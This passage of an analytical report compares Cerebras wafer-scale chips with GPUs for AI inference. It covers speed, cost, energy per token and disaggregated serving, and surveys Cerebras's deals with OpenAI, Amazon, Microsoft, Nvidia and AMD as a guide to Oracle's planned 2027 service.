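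The sample may not represent all agents, and Cerebras plans its own service around requests that average 64,000 tokens. Xie and colleagues argue that this average is low because Cerebras did not accept longer requests. In May 2026 Cerebras limited requests to its public service to 128,000 tokens, and almost half of the requests in the sample were longer. If Oracle's service has a similar limit, some agents will have to shorten their prompts or run elsewhere.

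Newer models need less cache. The Chinese company DeepSeek compresses keys and values before storing them, which Patel and Singh say reduces the cache by about a factor of ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and accepts up to a million tokens. Xie, Shan and Chu estimate that it needs about 20 wafers at that length, and about 40 to serve 256 requests at once. Even with compression, a customer who wants a dedicated cluster for such a model would have to reserve dozens of wafers.

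Cerebras can also move idle caches to a separate server that comes with each CS-3 and has 6 TB of ordinary memory. For example, an agent's cache could be stored there while the agent runs a program. Bringing back 32 GB would take about a twentieth of a second if four wafers loaded their shares in parallel.

GPUs have more room for batching. A B200 with the 140 GB model has 40 GB left, enough for 34 of the programmer's conversations. At each step it reads the weights once and all 34 caches, a total of 179 GB, so it can complete about 45 steps per second. Each user gets 45 tokens per second instead of the 57 a single user would get, but the GPU produces about 1,500 in total, 27 times as many.

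The additional calculation takes the GPU almost no extra time. A modern GPU can perform hundreds of operations in the time it takes to read one byte, and decoding for a single user needs only about one operation per byte. The WSE-3 can perform less than one operation for each byte it can read, so extra users soon add to its calculation time. It can still batch users, since several can share a synchronisation delay, but it runs out of memory and calculating power much sooner than a GPU.

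Long prompts make batching less effective on GPUs too, because users share the model's weights but each needs a separate cache. Davies and colleagues estimate that eight chips running the Llama model at 43 tokens per second per user produce 48,000 tokens per second in total with short texts, but only 1,500 with texts 32 times as long.

The more efficient design therefore depends on the speed a customer wants. Davies and colleagues estimated that, with the Llama model and short texts, a wafer-sized chip running at very high speeds per user would produce at least ten times as many tokens per watt as a chip with HBM. At low speeds, the wafer-sized chip would be nearly ten times less cost-effective. They work for Nvidia, which has an interest in the second result, but Xie, Nanos and Kan also conclude that wafers are faster and GPUs have higher total output.

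### Dividing the work between GPUs and wafers

Disaggregated inference uses the wafers only for decode, where they help most, because prefill does not need their bandwidth. During prefill, a processor can use each weight it reads for every token in the prompt, so a 3,000-token prompt allows 3,000 times as much calculation per read as a single decode step. Computing power therefore limits prefill speed, and GPUs provide a lot of it. Xie, Nanos and Kan put the WSE-3 at 15.6 quadrillion operations per second and a single Rubin GPU at 35 quadrillion, although the GPU reaches that speed only with less precise arithmetic.

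A coordinating program receives the request and sends the prompt to a GPU with free capacity. The GPU processes all the prompt's tokens, layer by layer, and stores their keys and values in its HBM. It then sends this KV cache over the network to the wafers, with each wafer receiving the part for its own layers. The wafers generate the answer token by token, adding each token's keys and values to the cache, and the coordinating program passes the text to the user. The weights never cross the network, because both groups of machines keep their own copy of the model.

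The programmer's 3,000-token prompt produces a cache of about 1 GB. Four CS-3s can receive it in less than 2 milliseconds if each takes a quarter of it at 150 GB/s. The agent's 96,300 tokens produce a 32 GB cache, which takes about 53 milliseconds to send. At 2,000 tokens per second, the wafers could have written about 100 tokens in that time, so the delay is noticeable but small compared with the time needed to write a 1,000-token answer. An operator can hide part of the delay by sending the first layers' keys and values while the GPU works on later ones. A slower network, or one shared by many requests, would lengthen the delay.

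Splitting the work does little to speed up decode. It mainly frees the wafers from processing prompts, so the same number can serve more users. AMD (2026), which is developing such a system with Cerebras, expects up to five times as many tokens per second per watt as from wafers alone. That figure comes from modelling by the two companies, not from a working system. If Oracle ran both stages on wafers, it would need more of them for the same traffic.

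The drawback is that an operator has to decide in advance how many machines of each kind to buy. Xie, Shan and Chu note that reasoning models have already increased the need for decode by writing long chains of thought, while agents have reduced the need for prefill by reusing the caches of earlier steps. An operator with only GPUs can move them from one stage to the other as demand changes. In a mixed system, the GPUs can take on different work, but the wafers are poorly suited to anything except decode.

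Cerebras also says it supports a finer division of labour, in which GPUs hold the KV caches and carry out attention while the wafers do the rest of each layer. This would solve the wafers' biggest memory problem, but data would have to travel to the GPUs and back in every layer. For the 80-layer Llama model, that means 160 trips per token. If each trip takes the 3 microseconds that Xie, Shan and Chu give for the CS-4's switched network, the trips alone would take 480 microseconds per token and limit the speed to about 2,100 tokens per second.

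### How much time an agent saves

Suppose an agent calls a model 50 times, one call after another. The model writes 1,000 tokens per call, and after each call the agent spends 5 seconds using a tool, such as a search engine or a program that tests code. At 100 tokens per second, the model takes 10 seconds per call, or 500 seconds in total. The tools take another 250 seconds, so the task takes 750 seconds.

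At 2,000 tokens per second, the model needs only 25 seconds, but the tools still take 250, so the task takes 275 seconds. Making the model 20 times as fast therefore makes the task 2.7 times as fast, and even an infinitely fast model could not make it more than three times as fast.

| Decode speed, tokens per second | Time writing | Time using tools | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 500 s | 250 s | 750 s |
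| 2,000 | 25 s | 250 s | 275 s |
| 4,000 | 12.5 s | 250 s | 262.5 s |

If Oracle installed a machine twice as fast as that, the task would finish only 12.5 seconds sooner, an improvement of less than 5% (last row). Faster tools would now help this agent more than a faster processor. If each tool took half a second instead of five, the task would take 525 seconds at 100 tokens per second and 50 seconds at 2,000, so the faster model would finish in less than a tenth of the time.

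An agent's developer could also use the extra speed to let the model write more. Sean Lie, Cerebras's chief technology officer, argues that fast inference allows much more reasoning and checking in the same time. In the example, the slower model takes 10 seconds to write 1,000 tokens, and the faster one could write 20,000 in the same time. The task would still take 750 seconds, but the model could compare several solutions or check its work before each step. The customer would have to pay for 20 times as many tokens, so whether this is worthwhile depends on how much they improve the result.

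## Measured speed, price and power use

In August 2026, Cerebras began serving OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, a large commercial model, at up to 750 tokens per second, according to *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast*, a post on Cerebras's blog (Er, 2026). OpenAI says this mode, called Ultrafast, is up to 14 times as fast as its standard service, which implies a standard speed of about 54 tokens per second. The machines were probably CS-3s, since Cerebras introduced the CS-4 five days later. Cerebras did not state the prompt length or number of users for the 750 maximum, which is well below the 2,000 tokens per second that Xie and colleagues estimate for the CS-3 on the largest models.

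Er adds that Sol runs 11 times as fast as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and five times as fast as the fast mode of Claude Opus 4.8. Those are different models of undisclosed size, so the ratios reflect differences between the models as much as differences between the processors.

GPUs can serve large models quickly too. Harris (2026), in *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast*, a post on Nvidia's blog, says that GPT-6 Astra also has an Ultrafast mode, which runs on Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs and writes up to eight times as fast as the standard mode. Harris doesn't give its speed in tokens per second. If Astra's standard mode were as fast as Sol's, Ultrafast would reach at most about 430 tokens per second, and Cerebras would be less than twice as fast as that.

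Cerebras advertises the CS-4 as up to 30 times as fast as GPU systems. StorageReview's *Cerebras CS-4* traces this figure to one model, gpt-oss-120B, on which Cerebras reports more than 4,400 tokens per second per user. The Next Web's *Cerebras launches the CS-4, its first multi-wafer system* notes that Cerebras did not name the GPU systems. Dividing 4,400 by 30 suggests they ran at about 147 tokens per second, and some GPU services are several times faster.

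### One model on many services

OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120B in August 2025, so any cloud can run it and outsiders can compare the results. It is old and much smaller than the models AI labs sell. It has 120 billion parameters and uses 5.1 billion of them for each token.

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models and services, ranks Cerebras first for speed. The firm's *gpt-oss-120B (low) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis*, which sets the model to reason only briefly, lists Cerebras at 1,652 tokens per second, followed by Eigen AI at 681, SambaNova at 679, Fireworks at 615 and Groq at 473. SambaNova and Groq use their own inference chips, while Fireworks built its service on GPUs. Cerebras is 2.7 times as fast as Fireworks, and even the CS-4, at 4,400 tokens per second, would be only seven times as fast.

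*Token Arena*, a benchmark of AI services, recorded nearly twice that speed on Cerebras's service.

| Source of the figure | Machine | Date | Prompt length | Number of users | Tokens per second per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebras | Cerebras's cloud | August 2025 | Not stated | Not stated | 3,000 |
| *Token Arena* (2026) | Cerebras's cloud | May 2026 | 10,000 tokens | One test request at a time | 2,988 |
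| Artificial Analysis | Cerebras's cloud | Undated | Not stated | Not stated | 1,652 |
| Cerebras, via StorageReview | CS-4 | August 2026 | Not stated | Not stated | Over 4,400 |

The results of the two outside tests may differ because of prompts, software or how busy the service was. Even a tester who sends one request at a time shares the machines with Cerebras's other customers, whose number changes from hour to hour.

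Older speed records are of little help in judging Cerebras's lead today. Cerebras reached 2,100 tokens per second in 2024, but on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, which uses almost 14 times as many weights per token as gpt-oss-120B. In late 2025, Cerebras (2025) said that most GPU services ran gpt-oss-120B at 100 to 300 tokens per second and attributed this to the H100, an Nvidia GPU from 2022. Customers can now buy GPU services that run the model at more than 600 tokens per second.

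### What one job costs

Tokens per second don't include the wait before an answer starts. Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* includes that wait in its estimate of how long a service takes to generate the text for an average task in the firm's main set of tests. The model reasons at length in this comparison, and the workloads include agents that call it repeatedly. The figures below, from late October 2026, cover six of the 15 services and exclude the time an agent spends running tools.

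| Service | Cost per task | Minutes per task | Seconds to first answer token | Failed requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebras | $0.76 | 0.9 | 2.2 | 0.7% |
| SambaNova | $0.49 | 3.0 | 6.1 | 2.2% |
| Groq | $0.32 | 3.7 | 5.2 | 4.7% |
| Microsoft Azure | $0.35 | 3.8 | 10.5 | 0.8% |
| Crusoe | $0.12 | 4.9 | 8.8 | 0.0% |
| CoreWeave | $0.07 | 11.0 | 20.0 | 11.9% |

When a programmer gives an agent one such task, CoreWeave, the cheapest service, takes 11 minutes and charges 7 cents. Cerebras finishes about ten minutes sooner and charges 69 cents more, or about $4 for each hour of waiting avoided. Crusoe is a better alternative than CoreWeave for someone in a hurry, and compared with Crusoe, Cerebras costs nearly $10 more for each hour saved. That is still cheap if a well-paid person would otherwise sit idle, but it is poor value for a company that runs 1,000 tasks overnight and doesn't read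 the results until morning. The company would pay $760 for Cerebras instead of $73 for CoreWeave.

Agents resend the same files and instructions with every call, so the price per token depends on how a service charges for text it has already processed. Many services discount this cached input. In late November, Artificial Analysis' *Cerebras* gave a blended price of $0.39 per million tokens, assuming 70% cached input, 20% new input and 10% output. At that price, 76 cents buys about two million tokens. If the tests had the same mix, the other services' charges for the same task work out to $0.25 per million tokens for SambaNova, $0.16 for Groq, $0.06 for Crusoe and $0.04 for CoreWeave.

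Core42 offered the same model on Cerebras machines in August 2025 for $0.25 per million input tokens and $0.69 per million output tokens, according to TechIntelPro's *Cerebras and Core42 Launch OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at Record Speeds in 2025* (2025). With the same weighting of input and output tokens and no discount for cached input, the average price is $0.29 per million tokens. Cerebras's own price is now about a third higher, even though prices for a model of a given quality usually fall over time.

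Cerebras looked like a better bargain in 2025, when Cerebras claimed 16 times the speed of the median GPU cloud for less than twice the cost. Among the 15 services in the October comparison, the median task takes 6.6 minutes and costs $0.32. Cerebras is now about seven times as fast as that for 2.4 times the cost. (The newer comparison includes other fast chips and measures whole tasks, so the two are only roughly comparable.)

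Answer quality can also differ between services, because they may store or calculate a model's numbers with different precision. Artificial Analysis tests each service with a small set of questions on tool use, expert knowledge and long documents. Cerebras scored 92% of the reference result, Groq 90% and CoreWeave 100%. Amazon's score of 104% suggests chance alone can move the results by several points, but a customer who pays extra for speed still has reason to check that the answers are as good.

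OpenAI charges a premium for speed on newer models. GPT-6.2 Astra costs $40 per million output tokens in standard mode and $120 in Ultrafast mode, according to OpenAI's *Flagship models*. The Ultrafast price will double to $240 on 1 March 2027, six times the standard rate. Some of OpenAI's Ultrafast service runs on GPUs, so customers are evidently paying for speed rather than a particular chip. Oracle could charge a similar premium for Cerebras computers, but Nvidia's customers can also sell fast tokens.

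### Laboratory comparisons

Commercial benchmarks test a whole service from outside. Academic researchers have run models directly on the wafers, which let them control the number of users and the length of the text.

*WaferLLM* used the older WSE-2 and reached 2,700 tokens per second for one request on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 840 on the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2. The wafer decoded nearly 40 times as fast as an A100 GPU but was only 1.7 times as energy-efficient, which implies that it used about 23 times as much power. The comparison is now dated, because Nvidia has released three newer generations since it introduced the A100 in 2020, and Cerebras has replaced the WSE-2.

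*MeshRT*, from the University of Edinburgh and Microsoft Research, is more relevant because it used the CS-3. Its main subject is batching, which is harder on a wafer than on a GPU. Users' answers end at different times, so a GPU server has a central program that replaces each finished request with a new one. On a wafer, having an outside computer do this takes about 7,000 clock cycles, longer than the piece of decode work waiting for the reply. But if the wafer keeps a fixed batch until the longest answer ends, it keeps calculating for finished requests. In the study's tests, batches of eight wasted 45% to 68% of the calculation this way.

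The researchers solve this by working out in advance which cores each change will affect and building the instructions for handling it into those cores' programs. Messages about finished requests then travel across the wafer with the ordinary data. The method adds 25 to 40 microseconds per token but raises total output by up to 56 times compared with WaferLLM. The low output of earlier wafer systems was therefore partly a software problem. Cerebras has its own software, so its customers may already have some of this gain.

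*MeshRT* then compared the wafers with Nvidia's H200, using texts of about 4,000 tokens. The table gives results for gpt-oss-120B on eight CS-3s and on 160 H200s, two setups with about the same rated power. The first pair of columns shows results when the operator favours speed per user, and the second pair when the operator favours total output.

| | GPUs, for speed | Wafers, for speed | GPUs, for output | Wafers, for output |
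|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decode, tokens per second per user | 276 | 1,647 | 107 | 564 |
| Decode, total tokens per second | 5,523 | 58,305 | 137,536 | 158,701 |
| Decode, tokens per joule | 0.027 | 0.270 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Prefill, total tokens per second | 2.3 million | 0.2 million | 7.4 million | 0.3 million |

The wafers were five to six times as fast as the GPUs for each user in both settings. They produced more than ten times the GPUs' total decode output in the first setting, but only 15% more in the second. On another model, Qwen3.5-35B, the GPUs produced more in total. The GPUs were also far ahead in prefill.

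Both sides of this comparison are estimates based on tests of less than a complete system. The researchers timed parts of gpt-oss-120B on two wafers and calculated how eight would perform. They also measured a small group of GPUs and multiplied the result, which favours the GPUs because it assumes that each one would produce as much in a larger installation.

The GPUs in the *MeshRT* comparison were lightly loaded, however. The totals imply that each group of eight GPUs served a single user in the first setting, and that each GPU served eight users in the second. Operators who want cheap tokens use much larger batches. For instance, SemiAnalysis' *Running gpt-oss-120b on MI355X* reports 38,497 tokens per second from one AMD GPU at 50 tokens per second per user, with prompts of 8,000 tokens and answers of 1,000. That total probably includes the prompts, since the GPU would otherwise be serving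 770 people at once. If so, the GPU would be generating about 4,300 tokens per second, still five times as many as each H200 in the *MeshRT* comparison. SemiAnalysis puts the cost at about one cent per million tokens.

The H200 and the WSE-3 both reached customers in 2024, but the H200 reads its memory at 4.8 TB/s, a quarter of the speed of the Rubin GPUs that Oracle already rents out. The short texts also limit the comparison, because typical requests from coding agents are more than 20 times as long and leave much less room for batching. *MeshRT* tested one smaller model with texts of up to 128,000 tokens, and the model's speed for a single user fell only gradually as the texts got longer.

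### Power per machine and energy per token

Xie and colleagues put a CS-3's power draw at 23 kilowatts, while *MeshRT* puts it at 27. ServeTheHome lists about 27 kilowatts for the WSE-3 and about 23 for the WSE-2, so the lower figure may come from the previous generation.

Xie and colleagues estimate that a CS-4 rack, which holds three wafers, uses 125 to 135 kilowatts, or 42 to 45 per wafer. The Next Web cites a similar estimate and notes that it is about half the power of comparable AMD and Nvidia racks. This difference does not show that the CS-4 is more efficient, because the AMD and Nvidia racks hold dozens of GPUs and can produce far more tokens in total.

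Energy per token is less certain. *Token Arena* estimated it for gpt-oss-120B by multiplying a wafer's rated power of 23,000 watts by an assumed 70% utilisation and by 1.2 for cooling and other overheads, then dividing by the measured 2,988 tokens per second. This gives 6.5 joules per token if one user has the wafer to themselves. The paper lowers the estimate to 0.18 joules when many users share the wafer. Neither figure is based on metered power, and the calculation counts one wafer although the model's weights, at half a byte each, take up about 60 GB and need at least two.

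The *MeshRT* results work out to 3.7 joules per token when the wafers are set up for speed and 1.4 when they are set up for output. These figures also rely on rated power, and they leave out the building's cooling. Estimates for the same model on the same type of machine range from 0.18 to 6.5 joules per token, mostly because of different assumptions about how many people share the machine.

A benchmark of speed for one user is a poor guide to output per megawatt. In the *MeshRT* comparison, cutting each user's speed by a factor of 2.6 lets the GPUs' operator produce 25 times as many tokens from the same electricity, while cutting it by a factor of 2.9 on the wafers produces 2.7 times as many. A tester who sends single requests sees about the same lead in speed for the wafers at either setting, and cannot tell which one the operator has chosen.

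Output per dollar depends on the same choice and on how busy the machines are. Xie and colleagues estimate that 40 Cerebras systems would cost more than $20 million, or about $500,000 each. Spread over four years, the price of eight systems comes to $114 an hour. If they ran constantly at the speeds in the *MeshRT* table, the hardware would cost $0.54 per million tokens in the faster setting and $0.20 in the other. If customers used only a fifth of the capacity, those figures would rise to $2.70 and $1.00. Electricity at $0.10 per kilowatt-hour would add only $0.10 per million tokens in the faster setting and $0.04 in the other.

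### Cerebras's efficiency claims

Cerebras has reported one large gain from a working system. On 14 November 2026, it began using AMD GPUs for prefill on its public gpt-oss-120B service and kept CS-3s for decode. Talpade (2026) reports in *Cerebras launches disaggregated inference* that output per megawatt rose to five times its previous level with no loss of speed. The result matches AMD and Cerebras's earlier modelled estimate. It is also plausible given how slowly wafers process prompts in the *MeshRT* tests.

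But Talpade gives only the ratio, for a few hours on one model, so readers cannot convert it into joules per token or compare it with a GPU-only system. The gain also depends on the traffic, because a service with long prompts and short answers has much more prefill work to move to the GPUs than one whose model writes long chains of reasoning.

Based on internal tests and projections, Cerebras claims the CS-4 delivers up to ten times the output per watt of the CS-3. Xie and colleagues expect a slight improvement at best, because the new machine doubles the wafer's speed by nearly doubling its power. The power figures above imply a gain of between 2% and 30% from the wafer alone. Cerebras may be comparing a CS-4 that has GPUs for prefill with a CS-3 that runs the whole workload alone. That would explain most of the difference between the two estimates, but the improvement would come largely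 from the GPUs.

Cerebras is targeting either up to 10,000 tokens per second per user or up to three million tokens per megawatt with the CS-5, due in 2027, according to ServeTheHome's *Cerebras Talks Going Rack-Scale with Their WSEs at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). The second target presumably means tokens per second, which would be 0.33 joules per token and about four times the efficiency of the CS-3s in *MeshRT*'s high-output setting. A machine set up for the highest speed will not reach the highest output. The figures also mean little for other models unless Cerebras names the model they are based on.

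### How far the results carry over to Oracle

Published speeds for gpt-oss-120B range from about 1,650 tokens per second on Cerebras's current service to more than 4,400 on the CS-4, so any speed forecast for Oracle's service depends heavily on which hardware generation Oracle installs.

Oracle's management of the machines could matter almost as much. In the October comparison, Microsoft Azure took 3.8 minutes per task, while DeepInfra, another cloud company that runs the same model, took 86 minutes and failed to complete almost a third of requests. Different chips are unlikely to explain a gap of that size, which looks more like the result of too many customers sharing too few machines. Oracle's customers could have the same problem if the company installs too little Cerebras hardware to meet demand. Customers who reserve a cluster would largely avoid it.

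The network will also add delay. Artificial Analysis measured 1.4 seconds to the first answer token on Cerebras's cloud in November, so an extra few hundredths of a second would make little difference to a single request.

Cerebras's $0.39 is a weak guide to Oracle's price, because Oracle has to pay for the hardware or share revenue with whoever owns it. The laboratory studies used A100s and H200s, and OpenAI's fast mode for Astra runs on Blackwell, but a customer choosing in 2027 will be able to compare Cerebras with Rubin GPUs in Oracle's cloud.

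## Cerebras machines in other clouds and products

OpenAI, Amazon, AMD, Microsoft and Nvidia reached agreements with Cerebras that became public in 2026. OpenAI's customers can already use models that run on Cerebras machines, but Amazon's customers are still waiting for a service that Amazon first promised for the spring.

### OpenAI's 750 megawatts

On 14 January 2026, Cerebras (2026) announced that it would deploy 750 megawatts of its systems for OpenAI, in stages beginning that year. If a CS-3 draws 27 kilowatts, that is enough power for about 28,000 of them, not counting cooling. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Signs $10 Billion Deal With Cerebras for AI Computing* (2026) reports that construction will continue through 2028 and that Cerebras will host the machines. Cerebras therefore has to find the buildings and electricity, whereas Oracle plans to use its own data centres.

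The first product came within seven weeks. In February, OpenAI gave ChatGPT Pro subscribers access to GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a coding model that writes more than 1,000 tokens per second, according to a company profile by the research firm Sacra. The companies had probably prepared it before they announced the agreement. Even so, Cerebras can evidently deploy a new model quickly when it runs the machines itself and has one customer's model to support. OpenAI called Codex-Spark a research preview, which usually means an early version with no promise of reliability, so its launch is weak evidence that Cerebras could have supported a general service at the time.

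OpenAI also limited access to its next model on Cerebras machines. In August, it offered GPT-5.6 Sol's Ultrafast mode to selected customers of its API, the interface other companies' software uses to call its models. Er wrote that access would expand over time.

Seven weeks later, OpenAI launched the Ultrafast mode of its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, on Nvidia GPUs. According to Harris, this mode was available from the start to API customers and to eligible users of ChatGPT Work and Codex. OpenAI may have chosen GPUs because it had too few Cerebras machines, because Astra ran worse on them, or because it already had a very large number of GPUs.

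A shortage of Cerebras capacity is plausible. On 12 November, Feldman said that the first computing capacity for OpenAI was behind schedule because contracts for data-centre space had been delayed (Sina Finance, 2026). In June, *Cerebras stock falls as a building shortage bites* (Dina, 2026) had already reported that a lack of data-centre space was reducing Cerebras's profit margins.

Cerebras had also begun "temporarily renting" its own systems back from an existing customer so that it could supply others sooner, according to its June results as quoted by Glancy Law, a law firm gathering details from Cerebras shareholders. A manufacturer would be unlikely to do this if it could easily install new machines, so buildings and power probably limited Cerebras more than the supply of wafers did.

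Reaching 750 megawatts is difficult partly because a typical site is small. Sacra describes a five-year agreement under which Cerebras rents 5 megawatts from WhiteFiber, a data-centre company. That is enough for about 185 CS-3s, and Cerebras would need 150 sites of that size to reach 750 megawatts. OpenAI has lent Cerebras $1 billion, which The Energy Mag says was for the early stages of deployment.

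### How much of OpenAI's capacity is live

Cerebras has not given separate figures for running and contracted capacity. In August it reported more than 600 megawatts "live and under contract for delivery by the end of 2027", according to StorageNewsletter's *Cerebras Systems* (2026). That total covers all of Cerebras's customers, not just OpenAI. In November, Talpade put planned capacity at 700 megawatts.

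A rough estimate from revenue is that OpenAI paid for 35 to 47 megawatts in the third quarter of 2026. In its June results, Cerebras (2026) valued the 750-megawatt agreement at more than $20 billion, or about $27 million per megawatt. If OpenAI pays for each megawatt over three to four years, a megawatt brings in $1.7 million to $2.2 million per quarter. OpenAI accounted for 34% of Cerebras's third-quarter revenue (Prior, 2026, *OpenAI Spending Worries Overshadow Cerebras*). Applied to core revenue of $230.9 million, that share is about $79 million.

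The payment period is a guess, and OpenAI's share may refer to a different measure of revenue, so the true figure could easily be half or double this estimate. It is unlikely to be several hundred megawatts, because OpenAI would then be paying a small fraction of the average price. By this estimate, OpenAI was using about a twentieth of the agreed capacity between July and September, which fits Feldman's admission that the first stage was late.

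### Amazon's delayed service

Amazon's plan is the closest precedent for Oracle's. Amazon is putting Cerebras machines in its own data centres and selling inference on them to its existing cloud customers.

On 13 March 2026, Amazon (2026) announced that its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), would split each request between Amazon's own Trainium chips, for prefill, and Cerebras CS-3s, for decode. Amazon's Elastic Fabric Adapter network technology would connect the two. AWS would offer this through Bedrock, a service that gives customers access to models from many developers. Amazon also said the CS-3s would have the same security and isolation as its other machines, through the Nitro system on which AWS runs.

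Oracle also has to fit an unfamiliar computer into its cloud's security, network and software, which takes work that a speed demonstration does not require. It may choose a simpler arrangement in which the wafers handle both stages.

Amazon first said that the service would launch "in the next couple of months", or around mid-May 2026. Sacra's profile still lists it for mid-2026. But in its August results, Cerebras (2026) expected the launch in the first quarter of 2027, which would be seven and a half to ten and a half months later than Amazon's first estimate.

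The most likely cause is the technology for splitting requests. Cerebras first used it on its public service on 14 November, for one model and with AMD GPUs, eight months after Amazon announced its own version. A shortage of buildings is less likely, since AWS has its own. Amazon may also have been slow to commit money. On the August earnings call, Cerebras's managers said the company's backlog included nothing from AWS or any other very large cloud company, according to Wallstreetcn's *Cerebras电话会* (2026).

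The first-quarter date, which gives AWS until 31 March 2027, still stood in early December. In November, Talpade listed AWS among the partners with early access to Cerebras's software for splitting requests, along with Fireworks AI, General Compute and Gimlet Labs. This suggests that engineers are still working on the project, but it does not confirm the date.

Amazon had also promised to put leading open models and its own Nova models on Cerebras hardware later in 2026. If it intends to sell these models through Bedrock, they will also be late.

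### Amazon's own fast chip

On 1 December, while the Cerebras service was still in preparation, Amazon introduced a competing product, Trainium3SR. It pairs the Trainium3 chip with a new Amazon chip that keeps its data in SRAM (Dotson, 2026, *AWS unveils Trainium3SR to bring faster inference*). Trainium3 handles prefill and the SRAM chip handles decode, the job Amazon gave the CS-3 in March.

Amazon demonstrated the system with its new model, Ergo. Xie, Ahmad and Chu (2026) report in *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon* that Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters and uses 55 billion of them for each token. Dotson reports that it generates 400 tokens per second on Trainium3 alone and up to 2,200 with the SRAM chip. That peak is close to the 2,000 tokens per second that SemiAnalysis estimated for the CS-3 on the largest models. But Amazon chose the model and the test conditions, and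 nobody has published a test of Ergo on both Amazon's system and the CS-3.

Trainium3SR is in limited preview, so some AWS customers can use Amazon's own fast chip before the Cerebras service that Amazon announced nine months earlier. Amazon plans to add Trainium3SR capacity over the next few months. It may still want both, because customers want more fast inference than it can supply alone. But CS-3 purchases now compete for money and space with a product whose whole margin Amazon keeps.

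Oracle buys its AI chips from other companies, so unlike Amazon, it has no chip of its own to favour. Cerebras may therefore face less competition inside Oracle than inside Amazon, though Oracle will also offer several rivals' chips.

### Microsoft's undisclosed deal

Cerebras disclosed an agreement with Microsoft with its third-quarter results on 12 November. Feldman told analysts that the companies had signed it a month earlier, which would be shortly before the Oracle announcement, and that revenue should begin "to show up in quarter one of fiscal 2027". Cerebras gave few other details (Wheatley, *Surging AI chip revenue and Microsoft deal boost Cerebras Systems stock*, 2026), but Feldman promised more in 2027 (ServerNews, *Microsoft стала третьим клиентом-гиперскейлером Cerebras*, 2026).

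Revenue in the first quarter would come two and a half to five and a half months after signing, a much shorter gap than Amazon's. However, Cerebras could earn that revenue while Microsoft's cloud, Azure, had nothing new for customers to order. Microsoft could rent capacity in Cerebras's data centres for its own products, such as its Copilot assistants, or buy machines and spend months installing them.

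The deal therefore does little to help predict when Oracle's service will open. It matters more for supply, because Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI will all want machines in early 2027, when Oracle may want them too. Cerebras also signed capacity agreements in the second quarter with Cognition and Lovable, which make AI coding tools. Cerebras says it is increasing its manufacturing capacity more than tenfold in 2026 and has secured the wafers it needs from TSMC. If so, Oracle may not have to wait long, especially as it does not depend on Cerebras for buildings.

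### The designs with Nvidia and AMD

On 1 December, Cerebras and Nvidia announced an agreement on a design that any data-centre operator can copy. Nvidia's GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell Ultra GPUs, processes the prompt, and Cerebras CS-3s generate the answer. Nvidia's Dynamo software selects the machines that handle each request.

Cerebras software called KVPortal runs on the GPUs and sends the KV cache to the wafers over Ethernet, according to GeekRadar's *NVIDIA and Cerebras split an AI answer between two machines* (2026). It uses remote direct memory access, which lets one computer place data in another's memory without involving the other's main processor. GeekRadar points out that a queue for the wafers could also cancel some of the time saved.

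Nvidia and Cerebras expect to offer the combination in Cerebras's own cloud by the end of 2026. Their 2027 roadmap adds Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 racks and Cerebras's CS-4 and CS-5. They are also exploring whether Cerebras machines could use NVLink Fusion, which lets other companies' processors use Nvidia's fast links between chips, and MGX, Nvidia's open standard for building racks.

The companies say that deployments in customers' data centres have already begun, which could mean anything from delivering the first racks to handling real requests. Voltgrid News' *Cerebras-NVIDIA Collaboration* (2026) notes that they named no customers and published no benchmarks or power figures. They also did not disclose the financial terms, according to The News International's *NVIDIA and Cerebras team up on disaggregated AI inference for agents* (2026). The fivefold gain in output per megawatt that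 Cerebras reported in November came from AMD's GPUs, so it does not measure the Nvidia design.

AMD and Cerebras announced a similar design on 23 July 2026. They planned to combine Helios, AMD's rack of GPUs, with Cerebras wafers and to offer the combined system in Cerebras's cloud in the second half of the year. The service that began on 14 November met that schedule, at least in part. Talpade says that the service uses AMD Instinct GPUs but does not mention Helios, and the service covers only one model. Cerebras aims to extend split inference to hundreds of megawatts, in its own cloud and at its partners, by the end of 2027.

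### Whether Oracle could use these designs

Oracle has not said that it will combine its GPUs with the Cerebras machines. Its October announcement came five weeks before the Nvidia agreement became public, so the omission is weak evidence either way. The reason to expect a combined system is that Oracle already rents out the Vera Rubin NVL72, the rack on the 2027 roadmap, and has agreed to install tens of thousands of AMD GPUs.

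Using existing GPUs would lower Oracle's risk. If few customers wanted the fast service, Oracle could rent its GPUs to someone else, and only the wafers would sit idle.

Cerebras offers its partners two ways to build such a system. They can use its complete software, which routes requests, runs both stages and moves the cache between them. Talpade recommends this to partners who want to launch quickly. Or they can use only the decode software and connect it to their own systems, which gives them more control but more to build. The decode-only version includes a simulated Cerebras machine, so engineers can start testing before the hardware arrives.

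With the complete software, Oracle would avoid much of the development that probably delayed Amazon, but it would still have to get cache transfers working on its own network. If Oracle wants to start the service early in 2027, it could run both stages on wafers at first and add GPUs later.

### Promised dates and results

The table is current as of 5 December 2026. Launching in Cerebras's own cloud requires less than launching in another company's, because Cerebras controls the machines, the software and the list of customers.

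| Partner | Announced | First promise | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 14 January 2026 | 750 megawatts, in stages from 2026 through 2028 | Two models launched, first capacity behind schedule | Cerebras; Bloomberg; Sina Finance |
| Amazon | 13 March 2026 | Bedrock service within "the next couple of months" | Expected in the first quarter of 2027 | Amazon; Cerebras |
| AMD | 23 July 2026 | In Cerebras's cloud in the second half of 2026 | In use for one model since 14 November | AMD; Talpade |
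| Oracle | 27 October 2026 | OCI service in 2027 | Not open | Sugue |
| Microsoft | 12 November 2026 | Revenue from the first quarter of 2027 | No service described | Wheatley |
| Nvidia | 1 December 2026 | In Cerebras's cloud by the end of 2026 | Customer deployments begun, no customers named | Nvidia; Voltgrid News |

If Cerebras's forecast of a first-quarter launch is right, Amazon's service will open nine and a half to twelve and a half months after Amazon announced it. If Oracle took equally long, its service would open between mid-August and mid-November 2027. That would keep Oracle's promise of a 2027 launch, but with as little as six weeks to spare.

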